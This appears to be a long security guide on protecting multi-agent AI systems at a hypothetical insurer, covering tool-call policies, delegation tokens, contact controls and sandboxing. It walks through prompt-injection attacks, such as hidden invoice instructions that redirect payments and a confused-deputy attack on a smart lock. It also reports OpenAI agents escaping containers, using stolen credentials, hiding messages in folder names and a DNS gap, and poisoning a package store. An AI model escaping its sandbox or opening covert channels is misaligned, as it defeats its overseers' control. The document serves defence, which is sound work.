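SEAgent applies a simpler version of the same idea to groups of agents. During each request, it builds a graph of how information has moved between the user, the agents, their tools and their databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against written rules. One rule forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents are in between. This catches confused deputies, as in a case that Ji and colleagues worked through. A malicious web-search agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the request because it came from the web-search agent.

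No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the researchers' tests. Without it, attackers hijacked the agent 39% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. On a second benchmark, which hid attacks in a database that the agent consulted, they succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on the kind of harm. The evidence for groups of agents is much thinner, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks and relied on the smart-lock case.

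SEAgent's restrictions rarely blocked ordinary tasks on a third benchmark. SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unfiltered, before recording health data or booking an appointment. Those two made up 5% of the tasks that needed three or more tools, and SEAgent blocked none of the simpler tasks. In a separate run with its memory component switched on, average accuracy fell from 73% to 68%, and accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. Each task took 3 to 6 seconds instead of about 2, and the model processed about a third more text. The rule checks themselves took less than a hundredth of a second. In longer conversations among several agents, the memory component reduced the amount of text by 32% to 39%, but the researchers had turned off the policies for those runs.

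The insurer should expect more false alarms than Ji and colleagues found. They measured attacks on one set of tasks and false alarms on another, and one of their rules forbids unfiltered outside information from leading to any important change. An ordinary claim breaks that rule, because a plumber's invoice leads to a payment. If the insurer correctly labelled its incoming mail as outside information and adopted the rule as written, SEAgent would block nearly every payment. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule mentions, so a forgotten rule leaves a security gap, whereas in Progent it would stop an agent from doing its work.

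Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. This test used GPT-4o, an older model, and automatically approved every widening of permissions. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. In a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent, with slight losses on some models.

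PAuth has the clearest figures for lost work. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 634 calls that departed from the user's task, for example by changing the payee or skipping a condition, and it caught every one. Of 100 legitimate tasks, 71 ran without interruption. The other 29 were too vague, so PAuth stopped to ask the user. One task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, and the researchers had to rewrite it to name her and the two channels. All 100 tasks ran once they had rewritten the vague ones, so PAuth didn't make any task impossible, but it did require people to be more precise than they usually are.

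In a simpler experiment, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replayed the same hijacked requests with different credentials. With broad credentials, 1,649 requests outside the agent's task succeeded, compared with none when credentials were limited to the task. In the paper's smaller test on AgentDojo, however, the agents also completed few of their legitimate tasks.

### A policy for an agent that drafts payments

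Worker 58 is one of the insurer's payment preparers. The head of household claims writes the following policy for it, borrowing several of ScopeGate's checks. The guard in front of the payments service enforces the policy. Payments that pass go out automatically unless the policy requires a person to approve them.

| Check | Rule | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read the current claim and its policy record, and draft a payment. Refuse everything else. | Head of household claims |
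| Claim | The claim number must match the one in the worker's token. | The token issuer |
| Payee | The policyholder's verified account, or a repairer on the approved list. | Staff who verify accounts |
| Amount | An ordinary positive number. All drafts on the claim together must stay within the remaining cover, and a person must confirm any draft that takes the total above $5,000. | The policy system and the payments service |
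| Repeats | One draft for each invoice, identified by the document store's own reference number. | The document store |

Mellafe Zuvic insists that none of these values come from a model, because an attacker who can change the worker's output could then change the limits as well. The most obvious ceiling, the amount on the invoice, is also unsafe because the attacker may have written the invoice.

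The $5,000 limit applies to the whole claim because otherwise five invoices of $4,900, totaling $24,500, would pass the guard without anyone reviewing them. Two workers on the same claim could also exceed the limit if each checked the total before the other had spent anything. Zhou and Zhang solve this by checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step.

The policy doesn't interfere with an ordinary claim. A plumber on the approved list has charged $1,840 for a burst pipe, and $25,000 of cover remains. Worker 58 drafts the payment, every check passes, and the plumber gets paid.

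Suppose an invoice contains an instruction for the worker to send $4,900 to an account in another country. The worker follows it and drafts the payment. The guard blocks the payment because the account belongs neither to the policyholder nor to an approved repairer.

In a cleverer attack, a policyholder who paid $1,840 writes a hidden instruction asking for $4,900 to be sent to their own account. The account is verified, the amount is under the limit, and no draft exists for this invoice, so the payment goes through and the policyholder gains $3,060. The Progent paper places attacks like this outside its scope, because the hijacked agent needs only the permissions that its task already requires. The insurer could make the attack harder by requiring the amount to match a quote that the repairer has sent separately, which is a form of endorsement. A policyholder and a repairer could still collude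 to get past this check, but that kind of fraud was already possible before the insurer used agents.

The policy can also block a genuine claim. For example, a customer who is abroad might ask the insurer to reimburse her sister, who paid an emergency plumber $1,200. The sister's account isn't on any list, so the guard refuses the payment and sends it to a claims handler. The handler should see the customer's original letter rather than a worker's summary, because a hijacked worker could write a convincing false one. After phoning the customer on the number in her file, the handler approves the sister's account for this claim only.

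### When to ask a person

People can handle cases like the sister's only if there aren't too many of them. Nobody could check every tool call, but drafted payments are more manageable. The insurer's workers complete 5,800 tasks a day, and if each claim takes four tasks, that makes about 1,450 payments. If 5% go to a person and each takes six minutes, the reviews take about seven hours, roughly one person's workday. At 29%, the share of tasks that PAuth interrupted, they would take 42 hours. The insurer's true rate is unknown, and the insurer needs to measure it before deciding how strict to be.

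People also approve requests less carefully when there are too many. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check a stream of technical calls, so they switch on automatic approval. Zhu and colleagues warn of decision fatigue when a program asks about every call. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the simulated user's habits. That interrupts users less than asking about every call, but the upper end would still wear most people out.

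Progent needs human approval much less often, because only 6% of its rule changes widened the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when the system approved everything. The small difference suggests that the rules themselves provided most of the protection, and that a tired reviewer would have let few attacks through. However, this was one benchmark, and its attacks aimed mainly to fool the agent. An attacker who knew about the reviewer might make the request look routine.

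A lasting approval can do more damage than a single careless one. When SEAgent blocks an action, it can ask the user what to do and offer the option "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent rule that overrides existing ones. If a busy handler chose this option for the sister's claim, a person might never review later payments that followed the same route. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval only while its conditions still hold.

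The joint guidance adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. Otherwise a hijacked agent could avoid review by describing a payment as routine.

### Safeguards in the model and outside it

The choice of model matters even with a good guard, because better models generally make fewer attempts to break the rules. In a comparison of 27 models under attack, reported by Mellafe Zuvic, the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorized call 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models, though there were exceptions in both groups. If the insurer ran its 290 workers on cheap models, the guard would have many more unauthorized calls to block.

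The model is also the only safeguard against some kinds of harm. Progent and ScopeGate control tool calls, so they can't stop a false statement in a summary. If a hidden instruction makes a worker report that a valid policy has lapsed, the customer may lose a payment even though no agent exceeded its permissions.

A model's good behaviour can't replace enforced limits on what an agent may do, but it works well alongside them. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, and 0.5% with it.

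Researchers disagree about whether a model may help write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic would exclude models even from preparing a policy in advance. Shi and colleagues accept rules from a model that has seen only the user's request, and use the solver to check later changes. Even without updates, the initial rules reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. PAuth also uses a model once, at the start, and restricts it to a very small programming language. Nobody could write rules by hand for every request a general assistant might get, but the insurer's payments are repetitive enough that a person can set the limits on amounts. A model could then be allowed to lower those limits for each claim, but not raise them.

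### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to treat efficiency as less important than containing risks and being able to reverse mistakes.

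If the insurer followed this literally, it would lose most of the value of its agents. People would have to prepare all 1,450 payments a day, which at six minutes each would take 145 hours, or about 21 people working seven hours each. The agents could also no longer read most of what they read now, because claims files are full of addresses, bank details and medical histories. They could still draft letters that contain no personal details, and sort incoming mail if those details were removed first.

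The guidance seems to allow for more than this. It recommends human approval before any high-impact action and describes how to increase an agent's access in phases, and an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would need neither. A reasonable reading is that an organisation should begin with low-risk work and allow more only after its controls have held up. The agencies also recommend considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work. For the insurer, payments to approved repairers for quoted amounts are a good candidate, because a conventional program could make them without a language model. The agents would still gather the paperwork.

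The insurer could start by having a person release each of the remaining payments that worker 58 drafts. Checking a draft takes less time than preparing the payment. At two minutes each, the checks would take about 48 hours of work a day, which needs seven people instead of 21. The insurer would save less than it had hoped, but it would find out how often the policy is wrong before the agents could send money on their own.

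## Passing authority from one agent to another

The policy for worker 58, a payment preparer, limits the payments it may draft, but not who may ask for them. If an invoice reader tells worker 58 to pay a bill, the payments service receives a request from a known payment preparer with a valid credential. The invoice reader isn't allowed to make payments, but nothing in the system checks this.

In the smart-lock attack that Ji and colleagues built, the user installs a search agent from a third-party store. Hidden instructions tell the agent to have the front door unlocked before each search. It has no tool for unlocking doors, so it broadcasts a request for help to every agent in the house. If no defence is running, the lock agent, which has the tool, opens the door. The researchers found the same weakness in other systems, including one whose agents message each other individually. The attack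 can also work without a malicious agent, because an honest search agent can pass on the request after reading it on a web page.

### Authority that can only shrink

The remedy is to make each request carry its own authority and to let that authority only shrink as agents pass it on. Let cap(0) be the set of actions that a person has authorised, and cap(n) the set open to the nth agent in the chain. Then at every handover

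cap(n+1) ⊆ cap(n).

The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second. An agent may pass on all or part of its authority, but can't add any. The last agent in a chain of any length can therefore do only what the person at the start authorised. Narrowing authority in this way is called attenuation.

Each action also has to trace back to a person's grant through a delegation chain, the recorded line of grants that led to it. Without this requirement, a team lead could use a standing credential to start a payment that nobody requested, and every later handover could correctly narrow authority that no person had granted.

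A drawback of the rule is that an agent can't hand on work that needs more authority than it has. A junior clerk can ask the payments department to pay a bill because someone there will check it, but a document-reading agent can't safely ask the same of a payment agent. The payment agent must get its authority from someone who has it to give, so the chain of delegation must branch above the document-reading agent instead of running through it.

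### Three handovers on one claim

Suppose an adjuster, an employee who assesses claims, gives claim 4471 to a team lead. The team lead has worker 217 read the plumber's invoice and worker 58 draft the payment.

| Handover | Chain recorded in the token | What the token permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster to team lead | Adjuster, team lead | Read claim 4471. Draft payments on it, up to $5,000 in total, to the policyholder or an approved repairer. | 2 hours |
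| Team lead to worker 217 | Adjuster, team lead, worker 217 | Read the invoices on claim 4471. | 15 minutes |
| Team lead to worker 58 | Adjuster, team lead, worker 58 | Draft one payment on claim 4471, up to $1,840, to the approved plumber. | 15 minutes |

An instruction hidden in the invoice hijacks worker 217, which tells worker 58 to send $4,900 to an account abroad. Worker 58 follows the instruction and must present a token to the payments service. If it forwards worker 217's token, the service refuses the request because that token only permits reading invoices. If it uses its own token, the service refuses because the token doesn't permit that payee or that amount. The service refuses in both cases whether or not worker 58's model detects anything suspicious.

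This protection depends on worker 58 having no standing payments credential. If the insurer left it with one for convenience, worker 58 could use that instead and would be in the same position as the smart lock. Hardy's solution for the Tymshare compiler similarly required the user to supply the permission along with the request.

### Getting a new token from a server

There are two main ways to produce tokens like these. In the first, a central server issues a new token at each handover. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines the standard method.

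For the second handover, the program running the team lead sends the server its own token, which shows that the team lead acts for the adjuster and may also list who is allowed to do so. It also sends a token identifying worker 217 as the new actor, and names the service and scope it wants. If the server finds both tokens valid and its policy allows the request, it signs a new token with its own expiry time. Worker 217 then presents this new token to the document store.

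The new token can record the whole chain, with the adjuster as the subject, worker 217 as the current actor, and the team lead nested inside as an earlier actor. But Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are for information only and that a service must not use them to decide on access. A payments service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because a document reader appears earlier in the chain, so the token's scope has to contain every restriction that matters.

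The standard also leaves much of the protection optional. It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The actor's token is optional, and without it the new token identifies only the adjuster, so services can't tell the agent from the person. An organisation may even let programs request exchanges without authenticating themselves, in which case a thief can trade one stolen token for others. An auditor of a system that uses token exchange should therefore ask for the server's rules.

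In the standard's main example, the recipient of a token exchanges it for a narrower one, so it holds the broader token first. That is reasonable between trusted services. But if the recipient is an agent that reads strangers' mail, the sender should make the exchange and pass on only the narrower token.

The recorded chain is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the individual steps have no signatures of their own, so an attacker with two or more genuine tokens could combine steps from them into a chain that never happened. The server normally signs each token as a whole, so an outsider can't simply edit one, but anyone reading the chain has to trust that the server assembled it correctly. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, proposes a chain that services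 can verify cryptographically.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

The second method doesn't need a server at each handover. A macaroon, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them. Its signature is a chain of codes. Let H be a keyed hash function, which turns a key and a piece of text into a code that nobody can produce without the key. K is a secret key belonging to the insurer. The server that creates the macaroon computes

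s0 = H(K, token number)

s1 = H(s0, "claim 4471 only")

and gives the team lead the token number, the restriction and s1. To narrow the macaroon for worker 217, the team lead uses s1 as the key for the next code:

s2 = H(s1, "read invoices only")

Worker 217 receives the token number, both restrictions and s2, but not s1. When the worker presents the macaroon, the document store recomputes the codes in order, starting from K, and checks that the last one equals s2.

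Suppose worker 217 deletes "read invoices only" and presents the rest of the token. The service computes only as far as s1, which doesn't match the s2 on the token, so it refuses the request. Worker 217 would need s1 to make the shortened token valid, but it can't compute s1 from s2 because H is one-way. Adding a looser restriction doesn't help either. A macaroon limited to $5,000 and then to $10,000 is still limited to $5,000, because every restriction must hold.

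The protection fails if worker 217 gets the team lead's own macaroon, which includes s1. The insurer therefore has to keep broader tokens out of any message or file the workers can read.

Biscuit, a newer format, does the same thing with public-key signatures. Any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret K, so an intruder in that service could create new macaroons. Checking a Biscuit token requires only a public key, which can't be used to create tokens, so Biscuit is a better fit when many services check the same tokens.

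Both formats work when the token server is unreachable, but they rely on the holder to narrow the permissions it passes on. A hijacked team lead can't add permissions to its macaroon, but it can pass all of them to a worker that needs only a few. With token exchange, the server can require a narrower scope and reject unsuitable recipients. The insurer controls all its agents and can run a reliable server, so it should probably choose token exchange for most handovers.

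Delegation also requires a way to choose the narrower scope. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which selects a scope by comparing its meaning with the task's and then enforces it with a macaroon. If the selected scope is broader than the task needs, the macaroon will still enforce that broader scope.

### The tests in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi combined the two methods in a broker that stands between agents and their tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. Only the agent a token belongs to can pass it on. The broker checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model.

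In tests, the broker blocked all four threats that had defeated the model of common practice, which used one shared bearer token: an agent misusing its legitimate authority, a stolen token used from elsewhere, an agent acquiring permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with overly broad access.

The paper also examines three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules. The three frameworks are vulnerable to all four threats by default, and they meet none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing authority at each handover, a traceable chain and enforcement outside the model. None of them is presented as an authorization system, so this is a gap for developers to fill rather than a defect.

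The Model Context Protocol did slightly better. It requires each token to name the server it is for, which partly protects against theft, and it provides short-lived tokens. But it has no way to narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next. The paper gives the protocol partial credit for key rotation and revocation in one table and none in another.

The researchers ran code only for LangGraph, using a scripted agent. They inspected the source code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification for the Model Context Protocol. These methods are enough to establish that a feature is missing, but the findings apply to particular versions, and developers may have added their own protections.

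Next, the researchers attacked the broker itself in 11 ways, such as removing a restriction, passing on a token that belonged to another agent, and using a token whose parent had been cancelled. All 11 attacks failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, which the researchers had made from random data or by altering real ones. Guessing a signature of this kind is practically impossible, so this second test mainly rules out crude programming errors.

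In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with the shared bearer token could always take all 8,100. With the broker, it could take only the actions in its task, an average of 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio depends on how small they made the tasks. If the insurer gave a worker a token covering 800 actions, a hijacker could take all 800. The more useful result is that the number of actions a task token allows depends only on the task. If the insurer doubled the number of tools and records in its system, a hijacker with a shared token could do twice as much damage, but a hijacker with a task token could do no more than before.

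The tests covered only a program of about 160 lines in an invented environment. The researchers didn't connect the broker to any of the frameworks or test it with a live model, and they haven't released the code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They also didn't test their employer's commercial product, which uses different components. But the case for attenuation doesn't depend much on these results, because it follows from how the tokens work. The paper has no data on how often narrow tokens would stop real agents from finishing legitimate work, so that question remains open.

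### Misuse within the grant

The broker can block the first threat, the misuse of legitimate authority, only if the attacker requests something outside the grant. A request within the grant passes every check, as the policyholder's $4,900 payment did.

On claim 4471, worker 58's limit was $1,840 because the team lead read that figure in worker 217's summary. Suppose instead that a dishonest plumber sends an invoice that hijacks worker 217 and makes it report $4,900. The team lead relies on the summary and issues worker 58 a token for $4,900. That amount is within the adjuster's $5,000 limit, the plumber is on the approved list, and the chain leads back to a real person. The payment goes through because attenuation only limits the authority passed down the chain and doesn't check the information the team lead used to set the amount.

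The adjuster's grant still limited the loss to $5,000 on one claim. The insurer could reduce the loss further by having the token server take the amount from the repairer's separate quote instead of an agent's summary.

Budgets need a separate check, because the rule compares each token with its parent and doesn't add up what the child tokens allow together. The team lead could give each of its roughly 32 workers a token to draft payments of up to $5,000 on the claim. Each token would be no broader than the team lead's own, but together they would permit about $160,000. The payments service therefore has to keep a running total for the claim, as worker 58's policy already requires. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, Bounded Agents, that keeps this kind of history, although its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

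A grant can also outlast its purpose. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent has changed the plan. If the adjuster learns at noon that the claim is fraudulent, worker 58's token stays valid until it expires. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel a new token issued from it, so short lifetimes matter here too.

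### Handovers between organisations

Once the plumber has stopped the leak, the insurer's agent has to book a drying crew through another company's booking agent. That company has no reason to accept a token signed by the insurer's server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman et al., 2026) describes how the insurer's agent can get a token that the other company will accept.

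The insurer's agent first finds the drying company's token server. It then exchanges its token at the insurer's server for a signed grant addressed to the drying company's server. That server checks the grant with the insurer's public key, which the two companies have arranged to trust, and tries to identify the person the request is for. If it can't, it must refuse the request. Otherwise it applies its own rules and issues its own access token, which the agent uses to make the booking.

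A grant should name only one server. If it named several, the drying company could present the insurer's grant to a third company. When the drying company needs a subcontractor, it has to repeat the process with its own grant.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues let the first server add, remove or change information in the grant. The insurer can therefore withhold details of its internal agents or a customer, but the drying company may then not receive the full delegation chain. In a dispute, the insurer will need its own records to show which agent made the booking and who authorised it.

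The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has approved this method, and the specification was awaiting final editing in August 2026. The IETF's ballot record mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server. Related drafts are less advanced.

| Specification | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Any handover through a token server | Published standard |
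| Identity and authorization chaining | Between organisations | Approved, awaiting publication in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Within one organisation | Draft of July 2026, agreed by the working group but not yet submitted for approval in August |
| Identity assertion grants | Between applications that trust the same login provider | Working-group draft of May 2026 |

Two organisations that already rely on the same login provider can use an identity assertion grant instead of arranging trust separately. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the provider issues the grant, so the user doesn't have to approve each connection. This would suit the insurer and its office software supplier, but a small drying company probably doesn't share a login provider with the insurer.

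The draft also leaves delegation between agents unfinished. A request may include a token for the acting agent, but the draft doesn't define what the provider should do with it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a program could pair a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate that agent's authority. The grant identifies the user and the application, so the receiving company would know that the insurer's claims system was acting for the adjuster, but not necessarily which of the 300 agents was involved.

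Transaction tokens solve a different problem, within a single organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived token attached to one transaction, with details such as the action and quantity fixed at the start. Every service involved receives the same token and can check those details for itself. At the insurer, the token might permit one payment of $1,840 on claim 4471. If an agent changed the amount along the way, the payment would no longer match the token.

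By default, the authority stays the same throughout the transaction instead of shrinking at each step. A service can request a replacement token, which may permit less than the original but never more. However, the replacement can last longer than the original, so a series of replacements could prolong the authority. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore advise limiting the number of replacements. They also acknowledge that a thief can reuse a stolen transaction token until it expires, unless the service keeps a record of the transactions it has already handled.

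NIST names transaction tokens as one way to narrow authority along a chain of agents, but the base design was made for ordinary services. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes also recording the acting agent in the token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent such actors across token types. McGuinness (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes carrying evidence of the chain to the next service without making the user log in again. These are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed, and they may change or disappear, so an organisation that builds on one now should expect to replace it.

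Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. According to Zhou and Zhang, it standardises how the two sides authenticate each other but offers only coarse permission scopes. The insurer's agent might receive general permission to make bookings when it needed to make only one, at one address, for claim 4471. The drying company's server would have to enforce the narrower limit.

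The insurer can't verify that it does. But the insurer can keep its payment tokens from the booking agent, send only the address and dates, and treat the reply like any other outside message.

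## Separating agents from one another and from shared services

The insurer's agents should also be cautious about messages from one another. If worker 217 is hijacked and falsely reports that a customer has withdrawn a claim, its team lead may close the claim. Permissions limit what each agent may do, but a hijacked agent can do much more by influencing agents that have other permissions.

An agent can also influence others by leaving text in a shared memory, a file or a common service, as about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents did at OpenAI. The influence can start without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system whose agents keep handing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some tasks fail, agents fill the gaps with invented results, and other agents accept these as true. One agent then picks a malicious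 tool, whose instructions spread because the agents trust each other by default.

### Who sent a message, and whether to believe it

Mutual TLS can prove which agent sent a message. The Directorate and its partners recommend it for all traffic between agents, together with a registry of known agents and a rule that rejects any agent or key not in the registry. These measures stop an outsider from posing as worker 217, but they don't help once an attacker has hijacked worker 217 itself, because its false report arrives with valid proof of origin.

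Whether to believe the report depends on where its contents came from and what the recipient will do with them. Zhou and Zhang note that information can influence a decision without granting authority. In their example, a retrieved document may supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither may approve sending the report to anyone else. At the insurer, the team lead could use worker 217's summary to decide which document to open next. Before the lead closes a claim, a conventional program should check that the customer's own withdrawal letter is on file.

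Fixed formats also help. Worker 217 could return a claim number, an amount, a date and one of a few permitted statuses instead of a paragraph. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a field that accepts only a number, although the number can still be wrong.

### Finding and closing the shared routes

The insurer should first list every service that two agents can both reach. It should work from its network rules and credentials, because a design diagram shows only the intended routes. The list should include anything that one agent can change and another can see. For instance, after OpenAI rebuilt its package store, agents wrote messages in folder names.

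For each service, the insurer then decides whether agents need to write to it. Letter templates change a few times a year, so staff can edit them and agents can have read-only access. But on some services, a user with read-only access can still change what other users receive. On 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw in OpenAI's package store to make it save the agent's software under a trusted package's name. Anyone who requested the trusted package could have received the agent's software instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The insurer can avoid this problem by giving agents a fixed set of packages that staff have approved.

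Where agents do need to write, the insurer should split the store by task. The workers on claim 4471 get a folder that no other worker can open. The insurer should split memory the same way, because if all the agents save notes in one searchable memory, a hostile note from one claim can turn up in another months later.

A list should name which agents may contact each other, and the system should block all other contact by default. A worker and its team lead need to communicate, but a household worker has no reason to contact a motor worker.

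Outbound connections should also be blocked by default, except to named destinations. The agents must not be able to add exceptions themselves. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in the company's cloud, which may have exposed some of its internal systems to the internet.

Finally, the insurer should check for indirect routes by asking what each approved service can reach and whether an agent can choose the destination. A document viewer that loads pictures from the web is an indirect route, as is a translation service that accepts web addresses. Even basic network services can provide one. 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got stuck on an ordinary search task on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI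 had begun tightening its network two months earlier.

| Service at the insurer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letter templates | All agents can edit | Agents read, staff edit |
| Claim files | One store, open to all agents | One folder per claim, open only to its workers |
| Agent memory | One store, open to all agents | One per task, deleted when the task ends |
| Software packages | The store fetches whatever an agent requests | A fixed set with no outward connection |
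| Outside contact | Any address | The messaging service, to people named on the claim |

### Containers, virtual machines and clusters

An agent that can run code may break out of its environment, and any rules enforced inside that environment then stop protecting other agents.

Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers use little memory and start quickly, but a kernel flaw can let a compromised agent take over the whole machine. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container to the machine running it, then moved through the connected systems. If the insurer ran 30 containers on each of ten machines, one escape could expose 30 agents and their 120 credentials.

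A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder must also defeat the software that separates it from the host. A very capable model can do this. 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI asked its own models to attack its defences. The models escaped from a small virtual machine onto the host, then got limited internet access through internal services. Agents in separate virtual machines on the same host also passed messages through the hardware they shared. 凤凰网 notes that in most of these messaging tests the researchers had told the agents which type of channel to use or given them a code, and that most of the channels were slow. The tests are therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of what they would do unprompted.

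Separate clusters have their own machines, networks and administrators. An agent that takes over one cluster gains no access to the others unless the clusters share a credential or a service, as Hugging Face's clusters did.

| Boundary | What a compromised agent can reach from inside | What it can reach after breaking out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Whatever the network allows, often including neighbouring containers | Every agent on the machine | Low |
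| Virtual machine | Whatever the network allows | The host and its other virtual machines | More memory and slower starts |
| Separate cluster | Other agents and services in the cluster, as far as its rules allow | Anything that shares credentials or services with the cluster | Duplicate services and more staff time |

The insurer can probably afford virtual machines. If each of the 300 agents needed an extra 200 megabytes of memory, the total would be 60 gigabytes, which fits in one large server. Running a separate cluster for each of the nine teams would be much more work, because staff would have to maintain and patch nine copies of every service. Two clusters might be enough, one for agents that read outsiders' mail and one for payments. This would follow the advice of the Directorate and its partners to put high-risk agents in separate domains.

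Network rules are still needed alongside all of these boundaries. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only through the package store.

### How SAGA controls contact

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for enforcing lists of permitted contacts. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of agents and a contact policy for each one. The policy sets who may start a conversation with the agent and how many one-time keys each caller may collect. A rule can name one agent or a group. The most specific rule applies, and a caller that matches no rule gets no keys. In one example, any calendar agent at a company may collect 10 keys, but Alice's may collect 15.

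To contact its team lead, worker 217 sends a request to the Provider, which checks the lead's policy and returns the lead's address and a single one-time key. The worker opens a mutual TLS connection to the lead and presents the key. Each agent then combines a secret key of its own with a public key from the other. This gives both agents a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't compute. The lead uses this secret to encrypt a token containing the worker's public key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The worker attaches the token to every later message, and the lead checks it each time. The worker doesn't need the Provider again until the token expires or reaches its request limit.

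The researchers tested SAGA against eight kinds of hostile agent. It stopped seven, including one without a valid certificate, one using a token issued to another agent, and one trying to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, so its messages got through until the token reached its limit.

Like that eighth agent, a hijacked worker could use the tokens it already had and contact any agent whose policy accepted it, collecting one key at a time. Syros and colleagues argue that these limits, along with the ability to block an abusive agent, would prevent a widespread outbreak, but none of the eight tests involved text that spreads from agent to agent. SAGA can reduce the number of agents that a hijacked worker reaches. The recipients still have to decide whether to believe its messages, and a single message might be enough to mislead a team lead.

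The delay SAGA adds is small. If an agent sends m requests and each token allows Q of them, the total is

(r + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where r is the time for a round trip to the Provider, c is about 7 milliseconds of cryptography, and the brackets mean rounding up. With Q at 10, an agent needs ten visits to the Provider for 100 requests. With Q at 50 it needs only two, but a hijacked agent could then send 50 messages before the Provider checked it again.

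Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents that scheduled meetings, filed expenses and wrote a blog post, and all of them finished their tasks. With the two agents and the Provider on three different continents, SAGA added an estimated 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds, an increase of less than 0.6%.

SAGA's weak point is the Provider. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) showed that an attacker who controls parts of the Provider can allow forbidden contacts, block permitted ones, or ignore an owner's order to shut out an agent. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA. The strongest remedy they tested runs several copies of the Provider and requires most of them to agree on each decision, but it handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as the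 original. Monitoring the Provider's logs for misconduct kept about 95% of the original speed, and having test agents check its answers kept about 85%, but these methods detect misconduct after it has begun. A hybrid that reserves the strongest protection for selected agents can run at up to half SAGA's speed.

The insurer could probably manage with the slow version. Its workers complete 5,800 tasks a day, and if each task needs one new contact, that is about one request every 15 seconds.

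### Checking messages and choosing a layout

Agents that are allowed to message each other can still pass on hostile text, so some researchers have built defences that monitor the messages. *G-Safeguard* (2025) looks for suspicious agents in the pattern of messages and cuts their links to the others. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports tests of G-Safeguard on groups of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. In most of the tests, group success means the accuracy of the agents' vote on an answer. In the test of attacks through tools, it means the share of cases in which most of the agents resisted.

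| Attack and task | Misbehaving agents, without and with the defence | Group success, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
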